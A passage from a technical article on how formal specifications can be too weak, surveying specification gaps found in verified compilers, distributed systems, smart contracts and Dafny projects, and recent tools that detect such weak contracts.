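With this definition, however, someone has to supply π to prove that a program permutes its input. The team therefore switched to comparing multisets. An extended report by Beckert and colleagues includes a proof in Isabelle/HOL, a separate theorem prover, that the definitions are equivalent. KeY uses this result as an axiom.

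Beckert and colleagues also had two versions of the order clause, one comparing neighbours and one comparing any two positions, and proved them equivalent by induction. Gerhart and Yelowitz had recommended this check, but Beckert and colleagues did it because the version comparing neighbours is easier to prove and the other is easier to use.

The 1976 shortcut, that a program which only swaps elements must produce a permutation, doesn't work for ips4o. The algorithm copies elements into buffers, one for each range of values, and writes each full buffer back over the part of the array that it has already read. Suppose the input is [2, 1, 2, 2, 1] and there are two buffers, one for 1s and one for 2s, each with room for two elements. When the program reaches the third 2, the buffer for 2s is full, so the program writes [2, 2] to the first two positions and puts the new 2 in the emptied buffer.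 The array is now [2, 2, 2, 2, 1], which isn't a permutation of the input because it has four 2s instead of three.

The loop invariant therefore requires that, for every value, the number of copies in the original array equals the number in the part written back, plus the number still unread, plus the number in the buffers. In the example, the count for 2 is 2 + 0 + 1 and the count for 1 is 0 + 1 + 1, which matches the input. The invariant doesn't count old copies in positions that the program has read but not yet overwritten. The proof also relies on a lemma that, wherever a stretch of the array is divided in two, its count is the sum of the counts over the two parts.

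The whole verification took about four person-months. The team wrote about 2,500 lines of JML for some 900 lines of Java. The KeY proofs came to about a million steps, of which the team performed about 4,000 by hand. Beckert and colleagues do not break this effort down between proving order and proving permutation. The `Permute` entry in their statistics, with 1,139 manual steps, refers to the phase of the algorithm that moves blocks of elements into place, not to the permutation property.

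An earlier KeY project gives separate figures for proving order and permutation. *Proving JDK’s Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, by Beckert, Schiffl and colleagues, deals with the standard library's routine for sorting large arrays of numbers. The team first proved only that the output is in order, which took about two months, including the work of splitting the code into manageable methods. Proving that the output is a permutation of the input then took roughly two weeks, not counting the work of designing a new lemma, adding it to KeY's rules and arranging for the second proof to reuse the first. These figures understate the relative effort of the permutation proof, since it started from code that the team had already adapted. It also needed more manual work, because KeY's automatic mode does not normally include the rules for sequences and permutations.

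The difficulty was again an intermediate state. The routine picks two elements as pivots, holds them outside the array while it moves the rest, and puts them back at the end. In the meantime, the array is missing two of its elements. The invariant is therefore that the array would be a permutation of the input if the pivots were stored at its two ends.

For a time, the quicksort project had proved only a specification that a loop writing zeros would also satisfy. The team treated this as a stage on the way to the full result. Other projects stop earlier. Researchers who used KeY to find a bug in TimSort, another sorting routine in Java's library, proved that their corrected version throws no exceptions, which is also true of an empty method, but did not prove that it sorts. AdaCore, the company behind the SPARK verification tools, names its levels of proof from bronze to platinum, with platinum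 meaning full functional correctness. It set out to reach platinum for a quicksort and developed the permutation proof from scratch. Such labels help a reader tell a deliberately partial specification from a mistaken one.

Even a careful paper can print a slightly different contract from the one that was proved. In the body of the quicksort paper, the top-level method may write only to the array. In the appendix's source code, its `assignable` clause also includes seven variables shared by the whole class, because the team had turned local variables into shared ones to split up the code. This is harmless as long as only one sort runs at a time, but a reader who relied on the contract in the body would assume a stronger frame than the one in the appendix.

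### What a default can supply

Omitting the frame clause has opposite effects in Dafny and JML. In Dafny, an in-place sort without `modifies` fails to verify. In JML, the contract above would let the method change anything if it had no `assignable` clause. The method would then be easier to verify, and the omission would show up only when a caller couldn't prove that its other data is unchanged.

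JML has a stricter default for termination, requiring a method to terminate unless its contract allows otherwise. In the ips4o project, this requirement exposed a bug that could make the original version run forever on an array containing the same value many times. The C++ code had the same latent bug, but it couldn't occur with the default settings. No clause of the ips4o contract mentions integer overflow, and KeY checks for it only if the user turns on an option, so someone who reads only the contract can't tell whether the proof covers overflow.

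All of these defaults work because it is sensible to assume that every program should stop and leave other data alone. A variable outside the frame should keep its initial value, but for a variable that the program is supposed to change, the relation between initial and final values depends on the task. Only the author knows whether an array should end up sorted, reversed or filled with zeros.

Results have no default either. Consider a division method that returns both the quotient and the remainder:

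```
method Divide(x: int, y: int) returns (q: int, r: int)
  requires x >= 0 && y > 0
  ensures exists r :: x == q * y + r && 0 <= r < y
{
  q := x / y;
  r := 0;
}
```

Filliâtre used this postcondition for a function that returns only the quotient, where it is correct. A programmer could easily end up with this version by adding the remainder as a second result and leaving the contract unchanged. But the `r` after `exists` is a new variable with the same name as the result, so the clause determines q and does not constrain the returned r. For 17 and 5 the method returns 3 and 0, and a caller who multiplies back and adds the remainder gets 15 instead of 17. Deleting `exists r ::` repairs the contract, because both remaining uses of r then refer to the result.

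A frame condition does not help here because a result has no value before the call for the program to preserve. A language can require the program to assign something to r, but this program already does. A tool could warn about any result that no postcondition mentions, but an author could silence the warning with `ensures r >= 0`, and the body above would still satisfy the contract.

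## 2011–2024: gaps in the specifications of verified systems

Sorting and division have short contracts and depend on little outside the program. When researchers went on to verify compilers, distributed databases and file systems, they added a model of the processor, network or attacker that the program has to deal with. The verifier does not check whether the contract or the model is right, and outsiders who examined such systems between 2011 and 2024 found gaps in both.

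### CompCert and a number too large for its field

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the C source requires. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, some in CompCert.

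Six of the CompCert bugs made the compiler silently produce wrong code. For example, the compiled version of `-1 <= (1 && x)` gave 0 instead of 1. All six were in the front end, which the proof did not cover. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to C's implicit type conversions.

Two other bugs came from the specification. On a PowerPC processor, a function reserves memory on the stack with an instruction such as this one:

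```
stwu r1, -44432(r1)
```

The instruction has a 16-bit field for the number, so the number must lie between −32,768 and 32,767. CompCert's model of the PowerPC did not include this limit, so it allowed an instruction that no real PowerPC has. The theorem guarantees that the output behaves like the source on the modelled processor. The compiler's postcondition was fine as written, but it relied on a faulty definition, as did the postcondition that used `MaxCorrect`.

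The developers had left out the limit because they assumed that the assembler, which turns instructions into binary code, would reject numbers that didn't fit. It did, so nobody got a wrong program. If it had kept only the lowest 16 bits, the number would have become +21,104 and the stack pointer would have moved in the wrong direction.

Yang and colleagues found bugs in the optimization stages of every compiler they tested except CompCert. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only one in which Csmith couldn't find wrong-code bugs, after about six CPU-years of testing.

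### IronFleet without deduplication

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months studying three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, for *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Each prototype keeps copies of the same data on several servers. Of the 16 bugs they found, 11 were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk, three were in the verification tools and two were in specifications. They found none in the distributed protocols, which are notoriously hard to implement.

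IronFleet includes a library that runs a service, such as a counter, on several servers at once. A client that gets no reply sends its request again, and the network can also deliver the same packet twice, so the library has to recognize duplicates. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled duplicate detection by changing seven lines, and the modified code still verified. With that change, a single request to add 1 to a counter could increase it by 2.

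The developers confirmed that the specification did not cover duplicates but did not accept that this was a mistake. The specification was meant to guarantee linearizability, meaning that operations appear to take effect one at a time, in an order consistent with when clients issued them. The developers said that linearizability, as they understood it, does not include executing each request only once, that the service running on the library could remove duplicates itself, and that they had known about the omission. They added a comment to the source code to make the omission clear.

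Fonseca and colleagues still counted it as a bug, because applications generally expect such a library to execute each request once. They also noted that the omission hadn't been obvious to them at first. Judged by its author's intention, the specification was loose on purpose. But users couldn't know this until the developers added the comment, which follows Gerhart and Yelowitz's first remedy.

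The patched server is not a trivial program, since it still replicates data, orders requests and replies to clients. A server that answered 0 to everything would violate linearizability, and one that never answered would fail IronFleet's separate requirement that the system make progress. The patched server's defect appears only when a request arrives twice.

The other specification bug was a vacuous check in Chapar, which is meant to provide causal consistency, meaning that a client who sees an effect must also be able to see its cause. In one of Chapar's example programs, a client stores a photo and then a post with the text "Uploaded". A second client reads the post and, if it says "Uploaded", reads the photo. The program should then report a fault if the photo is empty, but it checked whether the post was empty, which it had already ruled out. The check could never fail, even if the store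 delivered the post without the photo. Replacing `post` with `photo` in the condition fixed the bug.

Neither specification bug made the existing servers return wrong results, but other unchecked assumptions did cause failures. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or repeat packets. Fonseca and colleagues showed that a repeated packet could overwrite a newer value with an older one, so a client could read the reply to a request but not the request itself. In Verdi, a function generated from verified code used more stack memory for each log entry that a lagging server had missed. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server crashed while trying to help it catch up. Verdi's proof covered the function's result but not its memory use.

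### Counting the same collateral twice

Notional Finance runs a lending platform on the Ethereum blockchain. Its contracts, programs that hold users' deposits, had gone through three audits and formal verification. On 7 January 2022, an outside researcher using the name 0x60511e57 reported a critical flaw in them through Immunefi, a bug bounty platform.

Immunefi's *Notional Double Counting Free Collateral Bugfix Review* explains how it worked. To decide how much an account may borrow, the contract adds up the account's collateral. It looks in two places: a list of the account's active currencies, and a separate record for one "bitmap currency", a feature intended mainly for market makers. A currency that appears in both places counts twice. A deposit therefore adds a currency to the list only if it isn't the bitmap currency. But the function for changing the bitmap currency did not remove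 the new currency from the list. An attacker could exploit this in three steps:

1. Choose any unimportant currency as the bitmap currency.
2. Deposit DAI, a currency pegged to the US dollar. The contract adds DAI to the list.
3. Change the bitmap currency to DAI.

A deposit of 100 DAI would now count as 200. Notional explained that the attacker could then borrow large amounts without sufficient collateral. The researcher showed on a local copy of the blockchain that the flaw could drain all 26.2 million DAI from one market. Notional confirmed the report within an hour and disabled the function. Its proposed fix restored the function without the option to change the bitmap currency. The researcher received the maximum reward of one million dollars, plus 100,000 of Notional's tokens.

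The formal verification missed the flaw because part of the specification was vacuous, according to *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024). The paper doesn't identify the clause, but it cites a post-mortem whose title calls it "a tautological invariant", meaning a condition that is true in every possible state. *IronSpec* also describes the flaw as double spending and credits Notional with finding it. Immunefi's review instead describes double counting by the contract and credits the outside researcher.

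A useful clause would have required that the bitmap currency never also appear in the list, and the function for changing the currency would then have failed to verify. IronFleet's program did more than its specification required, but Notional's program had an error that the vacuous clause did not catch.

### Ten bugs in six Dafny systems

Goldweber and colleagues built a tool that looks for signs of weakness in Dafny specifications, and used it on six open-source verified systems that other teams wrote. They found ten specification bugs, at least one in every system. For each bug, they wrote a proof that the specification accepts something it should reject or rejects something it should accept. The systems' developers confirmed all ten.

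| System | Bugs | What was wrong | Authors' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueSat, a solver for logical formulas | 2 | One contract ignores the input; another covers only part of the result | Fixed both with a patch from Goldweber and colleagues |
| Eth2.0, a formal model of Ethereum's rules | 1 | The contract for `on_block` covers only part of the result | Confirmed |
| AWS Encryption SDK | 2 | The contracts for `Encrypt` and `Decrypt` say too little about the result | Confirmed |
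| QBFT, a protocol for agreeing on blocks | 3 | Two errors in the model of the attacker, one loose contract | Confirmed, along with a run that breaks the safety property |
| Distributed Validator, a protocol for sharing one Ethereum validator's work | 1 | The model of the attacker is too loose about the votes it can create | Confirmed |
| daisy-nfsd, a file server | 1 | Two operations may always report an error | Already knew of it |

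TrueSat decides whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. It first stores the formula in an object, but no postcondition of the method that builds this object mentioned the method's input. The method could therefore store any formula and still satisfy its postconditions. If a user entered "p and not p", which can't be true, and the method stored "p" instead, a solver that is correct for the stored formula would report that the user's formula can be true.

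The second TrueSat bug, the Eth2.0 bug and both AWS bugs share a cause. The method returns a record with many fields, and its postconditions cover only some of them. This is easy to reproduce with the bank accounts from the previous section:

```
datatype Account = Account(balance: int, owner: string, creditLimit: int)

method Deposit(a: Account, amount: nat) returns (b: Account)
  ensures b.balance == a.balance + amount
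{
  b := Account(a.balance + amount, "", 0);
}
```

The method adds the deposit correctly but deletes the owner's name and sets the credit limit to zero. A frame condition can't help, because the new account is a result, like the remainder in `Divide`. Goldweber and colleagues recommend specifying the expected value of every field. In Dafny, one clause is enough:

```
ensures b == a.(balance := a.balance + amount)
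```

It requires b to equal a in everything except the balance, so it also covers any field that someone adds to the record later.

The contracts of `Encrypt` and `Decrypt` in the AWS Encryption SDK also omitted the postconditions of the methods they call to do most of their work. Dafny verifies a method only against its own contract, so implementations of `Encrypt` and `Decrypt` that returned a single zero byte for every input still verified. The gap is more serious because AWS uses this version of the library as a reference for building versions in other languages.

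A natural relational clause would require that decrypting an encrypted message with the right key returns the original message. That excludes the zero byte but allows encryption and decryption methods that return their input unchanged. A contract for encryption must also cover secrecy, which is harder to state because it concerns what an attacker can learn from the output, and no single pair of input and output shows that.

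Daisy-nfsd is a file server with a proof that it handles simultaneous requests and crashes correctly. Its specification allowed both `GETATTR`, which reads a file's attributes, and `WRITE`, which stores data, to return an error every time. A real server can run out of space or receive a request for a missing file, so a tighter specification would have to allow some errors and say when each is allowed. Goldweber and colleagues, who had not worked on the system, found the gap in one to two hours, including the time to learn how it worked. The developers already knew of the gap but told them it was subtle.

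### Getting the attacker wrong

QBFT allows a group of computers, called nodes, to agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some of them are malicious. A node commits to a block by signing it with a "commit seal", and a block with enough seals is final. The safety property, Blockchain Consistency, is that honest nodes never end up with conflicting chains. Proving it requires a model of what a malicious node can do. In the usual model it can do anything except break the cryptography, so it can't forge another node's signature.

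The QBFT model prevented a malicious node from copying seals out of certain messages, including proposals for new blocks, although any real attacker could do so. It also allowed a malicious node to put honest nodes' seals into a proposal without having received them, which amounts to forging signatures.

The two errors hid each other. A malicious node could put forged seals into a proposal, but the rule against copying stopped it from taking them out and presenting the block as final. When Goldweber and colleagues removed that rule, the safety proof failed, and they then constructed a run of the system in which consistency breaks. The run relies on forged seals, so it reveals a fault in the specification but doesn't show that QBFT itself is unsafe.

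A model of the attacker works like a precondition. If it leaves out something that real attackers can do, the theorem covers fewer situations, and an unsafe protocol might pass. Including something impossible makes the theorem harder to prove and may even make it false for a correct protocol. Goldweber and colleagues wrote that all ten bugs could have allowed or did allow an incorrect implementation, and Silva and colleagues later gave a similar summary. The rule that permits forging, taken by itself, is an exception because it can only make more programs fail.

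QBFT's remaining bug was a weak postcondition. The function `getNewBlock` has a contract but no body, and the contract allowed it to return a block that already had a full set of seals. Even an honest node could then send out a block that looked final before any node had agreed to it.

The Distributed Validator protocol had a similar problem. In this protocol, several nodes together do the work of one Ethereum validator, which votes on the state of the chain and loses money if it casts conflicting votes. The attacker model was too vague about the votes a malicious node could create, and Goldweber and colleagues proved that this could lead to a violation of the safety property. In both protocols, their tool flagged the environment but found no weakness in the safety property.

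### How wrong can the accepted program be?

The IronFleet patch suggests that professional specifications fail more subtly than textbook ones. They rule out a program that always gives the same answer, but accept a plausible program with a single defect. CompCert's oversized number and Notional's double counting also fit this pattern.

Goldweber and colleagues introduce their paper with a sorting contract that the empty list satisfies, and call it "a mistake that many newcomers to verification make". The AWS and daisy-nfsd bugs don't fit that description. The AWS library was professional work, and its contract had the same kind of gap. It allowed an `Encrypt` that always returns a zero byte, which is as useless as the 1976 loop that fills an array with zeros.

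A program that does nothing would satisfy the specifications of some of the distributed systems. The proofs for Verdi and Chapar cover safety, meaning that the system never does anything wrong, but not liveness, meaning that it eventually does something useful. A server that never replies never returns a wrong result. Likewise, if no QBFT node ever adds a block, no two nodes can disagree. Proving safety alone is a legitimate choice, and liveness was not a goal of the Verdi or Chapar proofs, but users care about both. Nine of the 11 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in the unverified connecting code made servers crash or hang, and a safety property permits both failures.

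The kinds of gap each team found also depend on how it searched. Fonseca and colleagues removed a feature from a working server, so the resulting program was bound to be nearly correct. Goldweber and colleagues began by looking for contracts that don't mention the input or that leave part of the output unconstrained, as in textbook examples. Neither study can show which kind is more common, or how often verified systems have gaps. Fonseca and colleagues examined three prototypes, and Goldweber and colleagues examined six systems written in a single language.

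## 2024–2026: tools that search for an unwanted program the specification accepts

Gerhart and Yelowitz's absurd program test depended on a person to think of the absurd program. Since 2024, several teams have built tools that search for such a program, or for signs that one exists. Some of these tools prove that a specification is too weak. Others give only hints, and a person has to judge whether they matter.

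A forerunner comes from model checking, in which a tool explores every state that a model of a system can reach to check whether a property holds. Suppose the property is that a grant eventually follows every request. A system that never sends a request satisfies it vacuously. In 1997, researchers at IBM in Haifa published a way to detect such cases automatically by replacing part of the property with something stricter and checking again. In this example, the tool could replace the grant with something impossible. If the system still passes, it never sends a request, so the first result gave no information about grants. An engineer still has to decide whether the requests are missing by mistake.

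### Reading the contract without a verifier

The simplest part of IronSpec, the tool that Goldweber and colleagues used on six verified systems, doesn't call a verifier at all. About 300 lines of code read a Dafny contract and record which inputs and outputs its postconditions mention. The checker raises a flag in four situations:

| Condition | Severity |
|---|---|
| No postcondition depends on any input | High |
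| No postcondition constrains any output | High |
| The postconditions constrain only part of the output | Medium |
| The postconditions depend on only part of the input | Low |

The sorting contract that requires only ordered output gets a high flag because its postcondition doesn't mention the input list. The checker gave the first hint of five of the ten bugs in the six systems. Only one of the five had a high flag, for the TrueSat method that could store any formula. The other four had medium flags, and Goldweber and colleagues confirmed each one in less than an hour. A medium flag is weaker evidence because the fields that a contract leaves out may not matter.

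The checker detects which names appear in a clause but doesn't measure how much the clause requires. Adding `|b| == |a|` to the sorting contract removes the reason for the high flag, but a program that returns zeros still satisfies the contract. The `Max` contract that accepts 100 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] has no missing names either, since it compares the result with every element.

### Proofs about a single case

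Goldweber and colleagues also wrote small proofs about single cases, much as programmers write unit tests. Let `SortSpec(a, b)` stand for the postcondition of a sorting method with input a and output b. The following lemma, which is a statement for Dafny to prove, claims that the specification rejects a list with an element missing:

```
lemma RejectsLostElement(a: seq<int>, b: seq<int>)
  requires a == [42, 1, 500]
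  requires b == [42, 500]
  ensures !SortSpec(a, b)
{ }
```

If `SortSpec` requires only order, the claim is false and Dafny can't prove it. But Dafny also fails to prove some true claims unless the user adds hints, so a failed proof doesn't show that the claim is false. The tester therefore deletes the `!` and runs Dafny again. This time the proof succeeds, which shows that the specification accepts the incomplete list. If both versions fail, the tester has to add proof steps by hand.

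Similar lemmas can check that a postcondition accepts a correct output and that a precondition admits the right inputs. Goldweber and colleagues wrote 70 lemmas for small specifications in which they had planted bugs. Of these lemmas, 49 needed no hints, and the other 21 needed an average of 1.7 extra lines. The lemmas exposed every bug, but the test was easy because the same team planted the bugs and wrote the lemmas. On larger systems, writing a full set of lemmas took between a few hours and several days.

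The method depends on the choice of cases. Two of the 21 sorting lemmas passed on all ten faulty specifications because their cases were too simple. A tester who thinks to try a list with a lost element has nearly thought of the permutation clause already, so the lemmas help least when nobody suspects the omission.

### Wrong outputs made from ordinary tests

Programming tasks often come with tests that pair an input i with its correct output o. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, used them to generate cases automatically. His tool first checks that the postcondition Q accepts the correct output, by asking Dafny to prove the Hoare triple

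{true} x := i; y := o {Q(x, y)}

The program in this triple consists of two assignments, so the proof does not involve the real implementation. The tool then replaces the output o with up to five wrong outputs, one at a time, and retries the proof for each. The contract's score is the share of wrong outputs for which the proof fails. `ensures true` scores 0 because the proof always succeeds.

One task is to find the elements that two arrays share. GPT-4 wrote a contract with one clause that requires every element of the result to be in both arrays and another that rules out duplicates.

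For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the correct result is [4, 5]. The contract rejects [6], which is not in both arrays, but accepts [4] and [5]. As in the search contract in the first section, the first clause is an implication where the task needs an equivalence, so the result may leave out shared elements. The contract scored 0.6, although human reviewers had labelled it strong. The tool changes the correct output by dropping or inserting one element, so it can't produce the empty list from [4, 5]. But the empty list also satisfies both clauses, so a program that always returns it would pass verification.

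Lahiri's score counts a failed proof as a rejection, even though Dafny can fail to prove something true. He conjectured that such failures are unlikely here, because the tool scores a contract only after Dafny has proved that it accepts the correct outputs, and the proof used for scoring differs from that one in a single value. The tool could handle only 64 of the 153 specifications in the dataset, partly because it misread some Dafny files and partly because Dafny could not prove some true facts about concrete values. For example, proving that 97 is prime means ruling out every smaller divisor.

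*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) counts a verdict only when the verifier proves it, and it also tests preconditions. The paper's example is `changeCase`, a method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote a contract for it whose precondition allows only the characters from 'A' to 'z', which excludes valid inputs such as '+'. The postcondition guarantees only that a lowercase letter becomes some capital letter, so a program that always returns 'A' satisfies the contract. Because the precondition is too strong and the postcondition too weak, a single score wouldn't show what to change. Spec-Harness reports four scores, which measure separately whether each part is too weak and whether it is too strong.

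Both methods depend on which wrong outputs the tool tries. Lahiri's tool changes an integer by a random amount between 1 and 10, and any increase exposes the `Max` contract. Dropping or inserting an array element always changes the length, so a sorting contract whose only clause is `|b| == |a|` would reject every wrong output made this way and get a perfect score, although it doesn't constrain order or content.

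### Wrong outputs at random

Property-based testing evaluates a property on many random values, looking for a counterexample. Sergey (2026) applied it to specifications in Lean, a proof assistant, in the blog post *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (*Proofs and Intuitions*). He had first tried to prove facts about single test cases, as others do in Dafny. But Lean's logic leaves much more of the proof to the user or a language model, and a budget that covered dozens of cases in Dafny covered three or four in Lean. Property-based testing avoids this work because it can refute a claim with an example, without a proof.

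For a test with input i and correct output o, the method asks three questions:

1. Does the precondition accept i? If not, the test is irrelevant.
2. Does the postcondition accept o? If not, it is too strong.
3. Does the postcondition accept any other output? If so, it is too weak, provided that o is the only correct answer.

The first two questions take one evaluation each. For the third, Plausible, a Lean library, draws random outputs and evaluates the postcondition on them. Sergey's example is a sorting specification that requires the result to be in order and to contain each element of the input as often as the input does. Plausible quickly finds a counterexample, the output [0] for the empty list, which the specification accepts because it doesn't forbid extra elements.

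The formula as printed has another gap, which the post does not mention. Its index starts at 1, but Lean numbers positions from 0, so the clause skips the first element. For [3, 1, 2], the specification accepts [1, 2]. The sentence explaining the formula describes the clause as covering every element, so a reader who starts there has little reason to check where the index begins.

The chance of finding a gap at random depends on how many wrong outputs the specification accepts. For the input [2, 1, 2] again, suppose the possible outputs are the 1,000 lists of three digits. If the contract requires only order and equal length, it accepts 219 wrong lists, and a few random draws will probably hit one. If it also requires an equal sum, it accepts four wrong lists, and 500 uniform draws have about an 87% chance of finding one. If it requires the same set of values instead of an equal sum, the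 only wrong list it accepts is [1, 1, 2], and the chance falls to about 39%. A generator that favours small numbers would do better. Trying smaller inputs, which worked for the empty list, would not help here, because this contract accepts only one output for any input with fewer than three elements.

Random testing also needs clauses that a computer can evaluate. If a clause requires a number with a given property to exist but sets no limit on its size, sampling cannot show that an output violates the clause. Even so, Sergey reported that the method detected overly weak specifications in 10% of cases in leading benchmarks for verified code generation.

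### Mutating the specification

Mutation testing began as a way to judge a set of tests. A tool makes copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate change, and counts how many fail the tests. Goldweber and colleagues mutate the specification instead of the program, and use the existing proof in place of the tests.

They start from a program that Dafny has already verified. IronSpec makes mutants of its specification, for example by writing `<` for `<=`, and applies three filters to them:

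1. If the original postcondition implies the mutant, discard the mutant. The program is certain to satisfy it, so it provides no new information.
2. If the mutant makes the specification vacuous, discard it.
3. Run the full proof again with the mutant in place of the original. If the proof fails, discard the mutant.

A surviving mutant rules out some behaviour that the original specification allows, and the unchanged program still satisfies the mutant. The program therefore does something its specification doesn't require. For a precondition, IronSpec reverses the first filter and looks for mutants that admit more inputs.

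Suppose a method returns the larger of two integers a and b, and its author has typed `||` where `&&` belongs:

```
ensures m >= a || m >= b
```

A correct program satisfies both this postcondition and the stricter mutant with `&&`, so the mutant survives. For a = 3 and b = 7, the original accepts any m from 3 upwards, but the mutant rejects 3, 4, 5 and 6. A tester can see at once that none of these is the larger of 3 and 7. Other mutants also survive, such as `m > a || m >= b`. IronSpec orders the survivors by strength and shows only the strongest, here the one with `&&`.

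After the repair, the contract still accepts 100 as the maximum of 3 and 7, but this time no mutant reveals it. Changing one relation, connective or variable in `m >= a && m >= b` either weakens the contract or makes it reject a correct program. The missing clause is `m == a || m == b`, which no small change to the existing clauses produces. Mutation can find a wrong clause more easily than a missing one. When Goldweber and colleagues combined a faulty sorting specification with a correct program, none of the 50 mutants survived, which they attributed to extra loop invariants in the program.

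A survivor proves that the program does more than the specification requires, but the author may not care about the difference. Goldweber and colleagues classified 13 of the 61 survivors as false alarms. All 13 were among the 25 survivors from verified systems that other teams had written, so about half of the survivors on real specifications concerned acceptable behaviour. The other 36 came from small specifications with deliberate bugs.

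False alarms can still be useful. Eleven of them concerned the model of the attacker in QBFT, and some implied that the safety proof would still pass if the system contained no malicious nodes. This is harmless, since a proof that covers every possible attacker also covers the case with no attackers. But it made the team wonder whether the model restricted attackers too much, and their lemmas then exposed the errors in the model. These hints took a lot of computation, because each remaining mutant requires a new proof of the whole system. The longest run, on the Distributed Validator protocol, took 191 minutes on a cluster of 21 servers.

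### Mutating the program

A tool can also mutate the program and leave the specification alone. If a mutant still verifies, the specification accepts another program, which is close to what the absurd program test requires. However, the mutant may do exactly the same thing as the original.

FormalBench, a benchmark for Java contracts, scores a contract by the share of mutants that fail verification. Misu and colleagues computed this score for three contracts for `changeCase`, using 33 mutants. The empty contract scored 0.09, the language model's contract 0.36, and an exact postcondition 0.94. The ranking is right, but no contract can reach 1.0 on these mutants because two of them behave like the original. The empty contract scored above 0 because the verifier failed to prove a range check in mutated code, which the score counts as a detection. FormalBench also scores only the contracts that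 verify. In its published results, one model reached a perfect score although only 0.1% of its contracts had verified.

*POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) avoids both problems by running the mutants instead of verifying them. It contains 420 Python and Java methods from 121 open-source projects. Zhang and Zhai generated about 25 mutants per method, some by simple edits such as replacing a return value with `None` and others by asking a language model to introduce a defect. They kept only mutants that fail the project's own tests, which removes those that behave like the original. A set of postconditions counts as complete if the original method satisfies it on every test and every mutant violates it on at least one. By this standard, GPT-5's postconditions were complete for at most 17% of the Python methods and 43% of the Java methods.

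With this selection, if a project's tests never exercise some behaviour, the benchmark contains no mutant that breaks it, so a postcondition can ignore that behaviour and still count as complete. Zhang and Zhai also removed mutants that no postcondition in their specification languages could reject. They describe completeness measured this way as a proxy for how much behaviour the postconditions cover.

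### Proving that only one output is possible

Silva and colleagues wanted verdicts that other people could check without trusting the tool that produced them. DafnyCert therefore produces a certificate, a Dafny file that contains the evidence for its verdict.

To certify that a specification is strong, DafnyCert has to show that no input has two different acceptable outputs. With P for the precondition and Q for the postcondition, this means

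for all x, y₁, y₂: P(x) ∧ Q(x, y₁) ∧ Q(x, y₂) ⟹ y₁ = y₂

The tool turns this formula into a small method called a harness, which calls the original method twice on equal inputs and claims that the results are equal. For the absolute-value method, it would look like this:

```
method AbsTwice(x1: int, x2: int) returns (y1: int, y2: int)
  requires x1 == x2
  ensures y1 == y2
{
  y1 := Abs(x1);
  y2 := Abs(x2);
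}
```

Dafny checks the harness using only the contract of `Abs`, not its body. With `ensures y >= 0` alone, the results could be 3 and 7, for example, so the harness fails. Adding `ensures y == x || y == -x` means both results must be the absolute value of x, and the harness verifies.

The harness proves that there is at most one acceptable output, and the original program, which Dafny has verified, shows that there is at least one. An impossible precondition would make the harness verify regardless of the postcondition, so a separate validator adds `assert false` at the end and rejects the certificate if Dafny can prove it. This resembles the vacuity check from 1997, but a pass is not conclusive, because Dafny may fail to prove that the precondition is impossible.

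A harness that fails to verify does not prove that the specification is weak. In one example, the contract fixed the length of a list and the value of every element, so it allowed only one output. Dafny still could not prove that two such lists were equal until someone added a proof that compared them element by element. Of the specifications that turned out to be strong, 72 needed added proofs like this, with a median of 32 extra lines.

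### A ladder with one rung

If the harness fails, DafnyCert tries to prove that the contract is weak. A certificate of weakness consists of a mutant of the original program and an input that satisfies the precondition. Dafny must verify both programs against the unchanged contract, and running them on the input must produce different outputs. The contract therefore accepts at least two outputs for that input, and the mutant can't be equivalent to the original.

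The ladder method introduced earlier takes the heights of the existing rungs and `dist`, the longest step a climber can take. The precondition requires at least one rung, a `dist` of at least 1, and positive heights in strictly increasing order. The only postcondition is `ensures result >= 0`.

The original program climbs from the floor. Whenever the gap to the next rung is greater than `dist`, it adds (gap − 1) / `dist` new rungs, rounded down. DafnyCert searches for a rival in these steps:

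1. It generates inputs that satisfy the precondition, up to 200 of them, and records what the original program returns for each.
2. It makes mutants of the program and asks Dafny to verify each one against the same contract.
3. It runs the mutants that verify on the recorded inputs.
4. When an output differs, it writes the mutant and the input into a certificate and has Dafny check the file.

One mutant replaces the whole body with `result := 0`, which verifies because 0 ≥ 0. With one rung at height 463 and a `dist` of 1, the original program returns (463 − 1) / 1 = 462 and the mutant returns 0. The precondition describes a valid ladder in detail, but the postcondition requires only that the result be nonnegative.

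Step 1 is difficult when a precondition requires, for example, an array of strictly increasing positive numbers, because random arrays almost never satisfy it. DafnyCert therefore recognizes common preconditions and builds suitable inputs directly. It found at least one usable input for 96.4% of the methods with this feature and 87.8% without it.

Silva and colleagues added nine kinds of change to MutDafny, an existing mutation tool whose own changes are all local. One of the nine replaces the whole body of a method. They tested the additions on a random sample of 491 methods from VeriEquivBench, a set of programming problems that a language model had translated into Dafny. With every kind of change available, the search found a rival program for 404 of the 431 weak specifications in the sample. Replacing the body with default values, a mechanical form of the absurd program test, was enough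 for 73% of those 404 and needed only 0.6% of the mutants. The benchmark's methods are small and self-contained, so the 73% figure can't be applied to specifications that professionals write.

Silva and colleagues ran DafnyCert on 3,910 methods from VeriEquivBench and Dafny-Synthesis, another collection of programs that language models wrote:

| Specification | Certified automatically | Certified with further work | Total |
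|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 515 | 72 | 587 |
| Weak | 3,055 | 268 | 3,323 |
| All | 3,570 | 340 | 3,910 |

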